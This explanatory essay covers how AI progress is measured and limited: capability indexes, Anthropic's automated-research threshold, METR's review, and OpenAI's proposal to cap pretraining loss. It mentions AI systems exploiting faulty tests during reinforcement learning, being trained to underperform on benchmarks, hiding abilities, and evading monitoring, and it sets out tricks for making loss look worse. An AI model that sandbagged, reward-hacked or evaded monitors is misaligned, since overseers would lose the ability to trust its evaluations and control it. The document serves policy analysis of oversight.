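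On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra is only about four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Even on ARC-AGI, one of the steeper benchmarks, a four-point gain multiplies the odds of success by only about 2.3, which would raise a 5% success rate to 11%. So either success on this network depends much more steeply on general ability, or OpenAI's newer systems improved more at hacking than they did overall. Either way, a regulator watching the index would have seen a modest increase while results on this network went from no successes to success on every attempt. The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both systems Critical for cyberattacks.

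### Anthropic's index and its research threshold

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. It is fitted in much the same way but includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its points are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic can also rate unreleased systems. It uses the index to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

The policy sets out two ways to reach the threshold for automated research, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains. One is a system that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026, after readers found the original unclear. The doubling has to meet several conditions:

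- The pace is double what Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and also double the fastest extended progress it has seen without them.
- AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

An index can help with only part of this. It can show how fast scores are rising, but not why.

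Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first system to make the question urgent. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the scores of eight earlier systems, each its best at the time, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1 point above the line. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out when calculating the new pace because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so was not a new best.

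The size of the increase in pace depends on where the old trend is assumed to end. If the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it came one version later, at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. With the same scores, a policy threshold of 2 would be crossed only if the later break is used. The later break leaves very few systems in the new trend, so one unusually good system has a large effect on its slope.

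Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the jump. It had interviewed the people involved and traced the gains it could identify to human research. In an informal poll, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But research also depends on computing power for experiments, and Anthropic calculated that a fourfold increase in productivity would not double the overall pace of research.

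In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. It concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

### METR's assessment of the pace

METR investigated Anthropic's research between August and October 2026, and its main measurement was the slope of AECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a slope 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The interval includes the threshold of 2, so the index cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

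When METR included systems from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations METR considered. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster, or Anthropic may tune its systems to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warned that overfitting to benchmarks could have raised the main estimate.

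METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year, which is relevant to the policy's last condition.

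A related dispute shows how much can depend on a small difference. Anthropic's public risk report from August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR, which had seen the private version, calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. No index of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the systems of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking the systems had not crossed it.

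### A late start on reasoning training

The acceleration may be real but have little to do with AI doing research. After METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist (2024) proposed another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments begun that year. On Epoch AI's public index, the best systems began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when companies began training systems to reason at length. But when nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, OpenAI's systems accounted for that acceleration. Anthropic's systems did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

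Each company's rate of progress seems to have doubled only once, at a different time. If AI assistance had produced a second doubling, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore questions whether Anthropic's later acceleration had a different cause, and suggests that it came from the start of large-scale reasoning training.

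This explanation would account for why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' systems are included, since some of them had sped up earlier. It is also consistent with METR's view that AI was not the main factor in late 2025. At least one Anthropic researcher favored a cause other than AI, but the company redacted that cause from METR's assessment.

Two accelerations of similar size can have different causes, and reasoning training does not explain a pace that keeps increasing. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after, could fit the data from Anthropic's public systems alone. Adding the unreleased systems that METR had seen makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

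dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a smaller increase in pace, to 1.63 times the earlier slope, also matched the scores well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for staff to make use of it, gave 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that the pace is now about double but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. With so few systems and such wide margins of error, the scores cannot rule out any of these versions.

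Under Anthropic's policy, the company's distance from the threshold depends on which explanation is right. If reasoning training caused the rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, then 28.8 becomes the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. Doubling that rate would mean about 58 points a year instead of 31, and Anthropic would be far below the threshold. If help from AI caused most of the rise, the company is at the threshold or just below it. Continued progress at the new pace over the next year would fit either explanation, but a further acceleration would be hard to explain by reasoning training that had already reached a large scale.

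Anthropic's private records could help more than another year of scores, because they should show which changes to training produced the gains. METR saw some of this evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it.

### Reaching a threshold by forecast

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future systems, not on what it had observed in current ones. On November 9, Anthropic had written that its newest system, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen.

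There is good reason to allow forecasts, because the research behind faster progress is months old by the time an index shows it. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier filing that it once failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measured slope. The later filing did not explain which future systems Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

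Meeting the threshold does not halt development. The policy's plans include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff or by AI systems, and testing systems' alignment more thoroughly.

Anthropic has also begun to measure the causes of acceleration more directly. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September the company described how it tracks the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. If AI were choosing research directions as well as carrying out experiments, the first measure could reveal this before any benchmark score changed. Computing power is the easiest of the three for an outsider to verify.

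## Proposals to limit AI development by a single measure

A company that reaches a capability threshold usually has to take precautions, but it can keep developing. In late 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss limits at which companies would stop until safety methods caught up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for companies to slow AI development together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that his call did not specify how to measure the pace.

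In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss to limit AI development. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that loss is a useful research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit.

### How companies measure loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a system predicts each next token in text kept out of its training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." Suppose a system gives "really" a 10% chance after "I," "like" a 50% chance after "I really," and "chocolate" a 5% chance after "I really like." The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (2.30, 0.69 and 3.00), which is 2.00.

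Perplexity is the same quantity without the logarithm. Here it is e^2.00, or 7.4, so on average the system is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a good predictor can also store text in less space. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of one quarter takes two. At a loss of 0.99, the average is 1.43 bits per token, and at 0.76 it is 1.10, so the same text takes up 23% less space.

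Researchers measure the loss of the raw system before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practices tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. The loss therefore describes what the system has learned from text, not the finished product.

### Pachocki's case for one number

Pachocki argues that most of a system's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that other techniques mainly make use of it. If this is right, a single number, pretraining loss, could track the source of many different abilities. The claim resembles Spearman's view that one general ability contributes to scores on every mental test, except that researchers can measure loss directly instead of inferring it from correlations.

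The evidence is a series of losses for OpenAI's systems, all measured on the same sample of the company's internal code. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss. The middle column below converts each loss into the probability the system would have given each correct token if it had given them all the same probability.

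| Loss | Probability of each correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to a series of long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

The last row is a forecast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at that level but does not know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Mowshowitz on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Computing power and training methods also improved over these four years,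 so the same abilities would correlate with many other measures of progress.

Developers can set a limit without knowing which ability comes next. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning a system writes out. Pachocki expects those monitors to become less reliable as systems improve.

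According to 杨, Pachocki also concedes that loss has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies test on different texts. Loss does not correspond directly to practical tasks, and reasoning at length can greatly improve a system's results without lowering its loss. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a given text. Some choices, such as what a programmer names a variable, are unpredictable even for a perfect system.

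That unknown floor affects how large each improvement is. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.30, it removed about a quarter. Pachocki acknowledges that near the floor, a tiny fall in loss could bring a large gain in intelligence. Loss has a clear unit and a true zero, but equal falls in loss do not necessarily produce equal gains in capability.

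On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI with Pachocki, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with developers required to show that their safeguards are sufficient before exceeding each limit. The limits could rise over time. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is too harsh if companies would have to stop at each limit until they showed their safeguards were sufficient, but the proposal depends on who judges whether they have.

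The two proposals are also harder to combine than they seem. Altman and Brockman want limits relative to human ability, but human performance is not a useful reference point for loss. Even early language models predicted the next token better than people do, although people were much better at most other things.

### The gains that loss leaves out

Kaplan first objects that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. To show this, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the approximate figures.

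| System | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal losses, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If companies had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, OpenAI could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5, the weaker system.

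One could reply that loss measures a system's potential, which later training brings out. OpenAI trained o3, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering. With the same training, GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3, and stopping it first would then make more sense. But a limit on potential has to allow for the best results anyone could get from a system through later training, and those results improve as reinforcement learning improves. Someone who set a limit in 2024 based on GPT-4o would not have known that a system with almost the same loss would reach 149.

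Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws on advanced AI mostly assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Caputo also saw growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall." OpenAI's pretraining losses in 2026 show that it has not, but a rule that covers only pretraining still misses progress made by other methods.

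### Ways around a loss limit

The second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains Kaplan's point that changes to training can raise the loss without making the system weaker.

A crude trick could make a system appear less capable than it is. Suppose a developer alters a system with a loss of 0.76 so that it always puts 11% of its probability on a meaningless token that never occurs. The probability of every correct token falls to 89% of what it was, which adds 0.12 to the loss. The system's measured loss is now 0.88, about the level of GPT-4.5, but ignoring the meaningless token would restore all of its ability.

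An auditor who could see the probabilities would catch this trick, but others look more like ordinary research decisions. Showing the system only the previous few lines of a program, instead of the whole file, makes the next token harder to predict. A developer could also hold back some of the best training material until after measuring the loss.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman also expected developers to find ways to raise a model's loss with little harm to its useful abilities. Davidmanheim replied that loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, unless a developer sabotages it. This is plausible when companies want their models to look capable, because a low loss on unseen text is hard to fake. But a limit gives companies a reason to make their models look less capable, and it is much easier to raise the loss than to fake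 a low one.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score. If a training environment gives full marks for code that passes a faulty test, the system may learn to exploit faulty tests. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents of misbehavior. This makes it hard to defend leaving reinforcement learning unlimited, though it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is always riskier than pretraining.

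According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that companies could use a pause to find better training methods, then apply them all at once when the limit rose or someone broke it. Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument for limiting AI research itself as well as the systems it produces.

These objections don't refute the proposal as Pachocki worded it, because the limits would also use other measurements. But they do show that those measurements would have to cover reinforcement learning and that outsiders would have to check how companies calculate the loss.

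### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's figures also raise the question of whether AI progress has suddenly accelerated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's public systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the edge of Pachocki's forecast, in about five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

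The factor of seven depends on how one draws the earlier line. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came at the beginning, from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, which was released less than four months after ChatGPT. Two years later, o3 was still at 0.902. The earlier line therefore averages a steep drop and a long plateau. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on the fit.

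The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the published losses may not correct for this. The newer method tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If GPT-4o's tokens were 5% longer, its loss of 0.904 would equal 0.861 on GPT-4's tokens. Some of the apparent plateau would then be real progress, and the acceleration in 2026 would be smaller.

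The choice of text could also affect the measurement. OpenAI's systems now write much of the company's code. If the sample includes some of that code, newer systems may predict it easily because it resembles their own output.

Even a real acceleration need not come from AI speeding up research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI struggled to expand pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Brockman described the system behind the change, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, the steep fall partly reflects a company catching up. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation to prefer until someone offers a better one.

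Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published with the reply, gives some support to gw. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, according to Techkoll. One would expect this if OpenAI had a backlog of improvements and Anthropic did not.

Capability indexes and loss differ on when OpenAI sped up, so someone tracking only one of them would have missed an acceleration. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, as nostalgebraist showed, while its loss hardly changed. Its loss then fell steeply in 2026, but METR found no matching change of pace in Epoch's index or its own.

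On December 5, METR's researchers hypothesized that systems differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a longer answer to reason. They suggested that OpenAI may have improved mainly reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and mainly prediction in 2026, while the indexes rose steadily because they reflect both. If they are right, loss and an index can both be accurate even when only one of them shows progress accelerating.

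### Comparing companies that test on different text

A shared limit also requires comparable numbers from every company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's systems divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. For example, if two systems predict the same 1,000 characters of code equally well, the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to the text might add up to 225 for each. The system that divides the code into more tokens would still have a lower loss per token, because the same total is divided by a larger number.

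| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 300 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Loss per character | 0.225 | 0.225 |

A limit of 0.80 per token would stop only system B. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference. OpenAI employees replied to this criticism that this adjustment would be easy.

Adjusting for the text itself is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so Kaplan thinks only the shapes of their curves are comparable, not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A company that tests on repetitive code will have a lower loss than one that tests on varied essays, even if their systems are identical.

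An independent body could measure every system's loss on the same secret text. It would have to choose the mixture of code, prose and languages, and a system trained mostly on code would reach the limit sooner on some mixtures than on others. A limit based on loss therefore still requires choosing tasks and weights, though the choice is less visible than in an index of named benchmarks.

A simpler arrangement would give each company a limit measured on its own test text. Each company could keep its data private, and the measurements would show whether its systems were improving. However, the companies would need another way to determine whether their limits were equally strict.

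### Whether Kaplan's index has the same problems

Kaplan uses one index to show that another single number is inadequate. AECI's scores depend on the choice of benchmarks, some of which are Anthropic's own. Most indexes heavily weight mathematics and programming, where reasoning systems are strongest. GPT-4.5 might compare better with o3 on an index weighted toward writing or general knowledge, so calling GPT-4.5 the weaker system assumes a particular mix of tasks.

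The sizes of the gaps are also open to question, but Kaplan's argument depends mostly on the order of the systems. As a partial check, Epoch AI's public index puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, the same order as AECI but with a smaller gap. The argument is strongest for GPT-4o and o1. Their losses are nearly identical, so loss cannot account for any substantial difference in ability between the finished systems.

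AECI would also have weaknesses as a limit. Developers can track the loss throughout pretraining and stop partway, but they can calculate AECI only once a system can take the benchmarks. They could also lower a system's score by training it to underperform on tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to Anthropic's method, explains that the index can estimate a score from any subset of the benchmarks. This is useful when data are incomplete, but it would let a company report the subset on which its system looks weakest. A limit would have to fix the benchmarks in advance, and companies would have to replace them as systems approached full marks.

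### One limit or several

Kaplan does not propose AECI as the only limit. According to 凤凰网, the reply recommends tracking, alongside loss, a system's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to oaoage, Kaplan also offers to share data with OpenAI and other companies, but calls the evidence preliminary and says there is no reliable science of alignment yet.

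Each of these measures covers something that loss leaves out, but using several of them requires deciding how to combine them. Suppose each of three measures misses a dangerous system 30% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | 30% | 10% |
| Stop if any of the three passes its limit | 3% | 27% |
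| Stop only if all three pass their limits | 66% | 0.1% |

Stopping at any one of the three limits catches far more dangerous systems, and a developer would have to manipulate all three measures to get around it. It also needs no weights, so nobody has to decide how many points of AECI make up for a given ability to evade monitoring. In practice, the gain would be smaller than in the table because the errors would be related. A system that hides its abilities could score low on several tests at once.

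The drawback is that rival companies have to agree on three definitions and three limits instead of one. Indexes already exist for capability after training. The ability to evade monitoring is harder to measure because it depends on the monitor, so a better monitor would lower a system's score even if the system stayed the same. The effect of AI on research is harder still to measure, as METR's months at Anthropic showed.

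Others would limit what companies put into development. Stein-Perlman's first choice is a cap on computing power. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies use to improve AI's abilities. They try to define that work so that companies can't avoid the limit by relabeling it. Their simplest definition counts everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research, but would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work on capabilities.

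A cap that covered reinforcement learning as well as pretraining would answer Kaplan's third objection, but companies could still get more out of the same computers. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase considers loss a better basis for limits than computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

Loss, like computing power, may be most useful for deciding when to test. Developers could agree to pause pretraining at a given loss for outside testing, then base the decision to continue or release on the finished system's abilities and how well people can monitor it.

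The time available for testing would matter too. Amodei announced a plan on November 30 under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier system to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Kaplan's measures could accompany this plan. Two weeks is enough to run many benchmarks, but METR spent about three months studying the pace of Anthropic's research and still could not determine what had caused the acceleration. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. These evaluators could follow the slower measures continuously instead of starting over with each new system.
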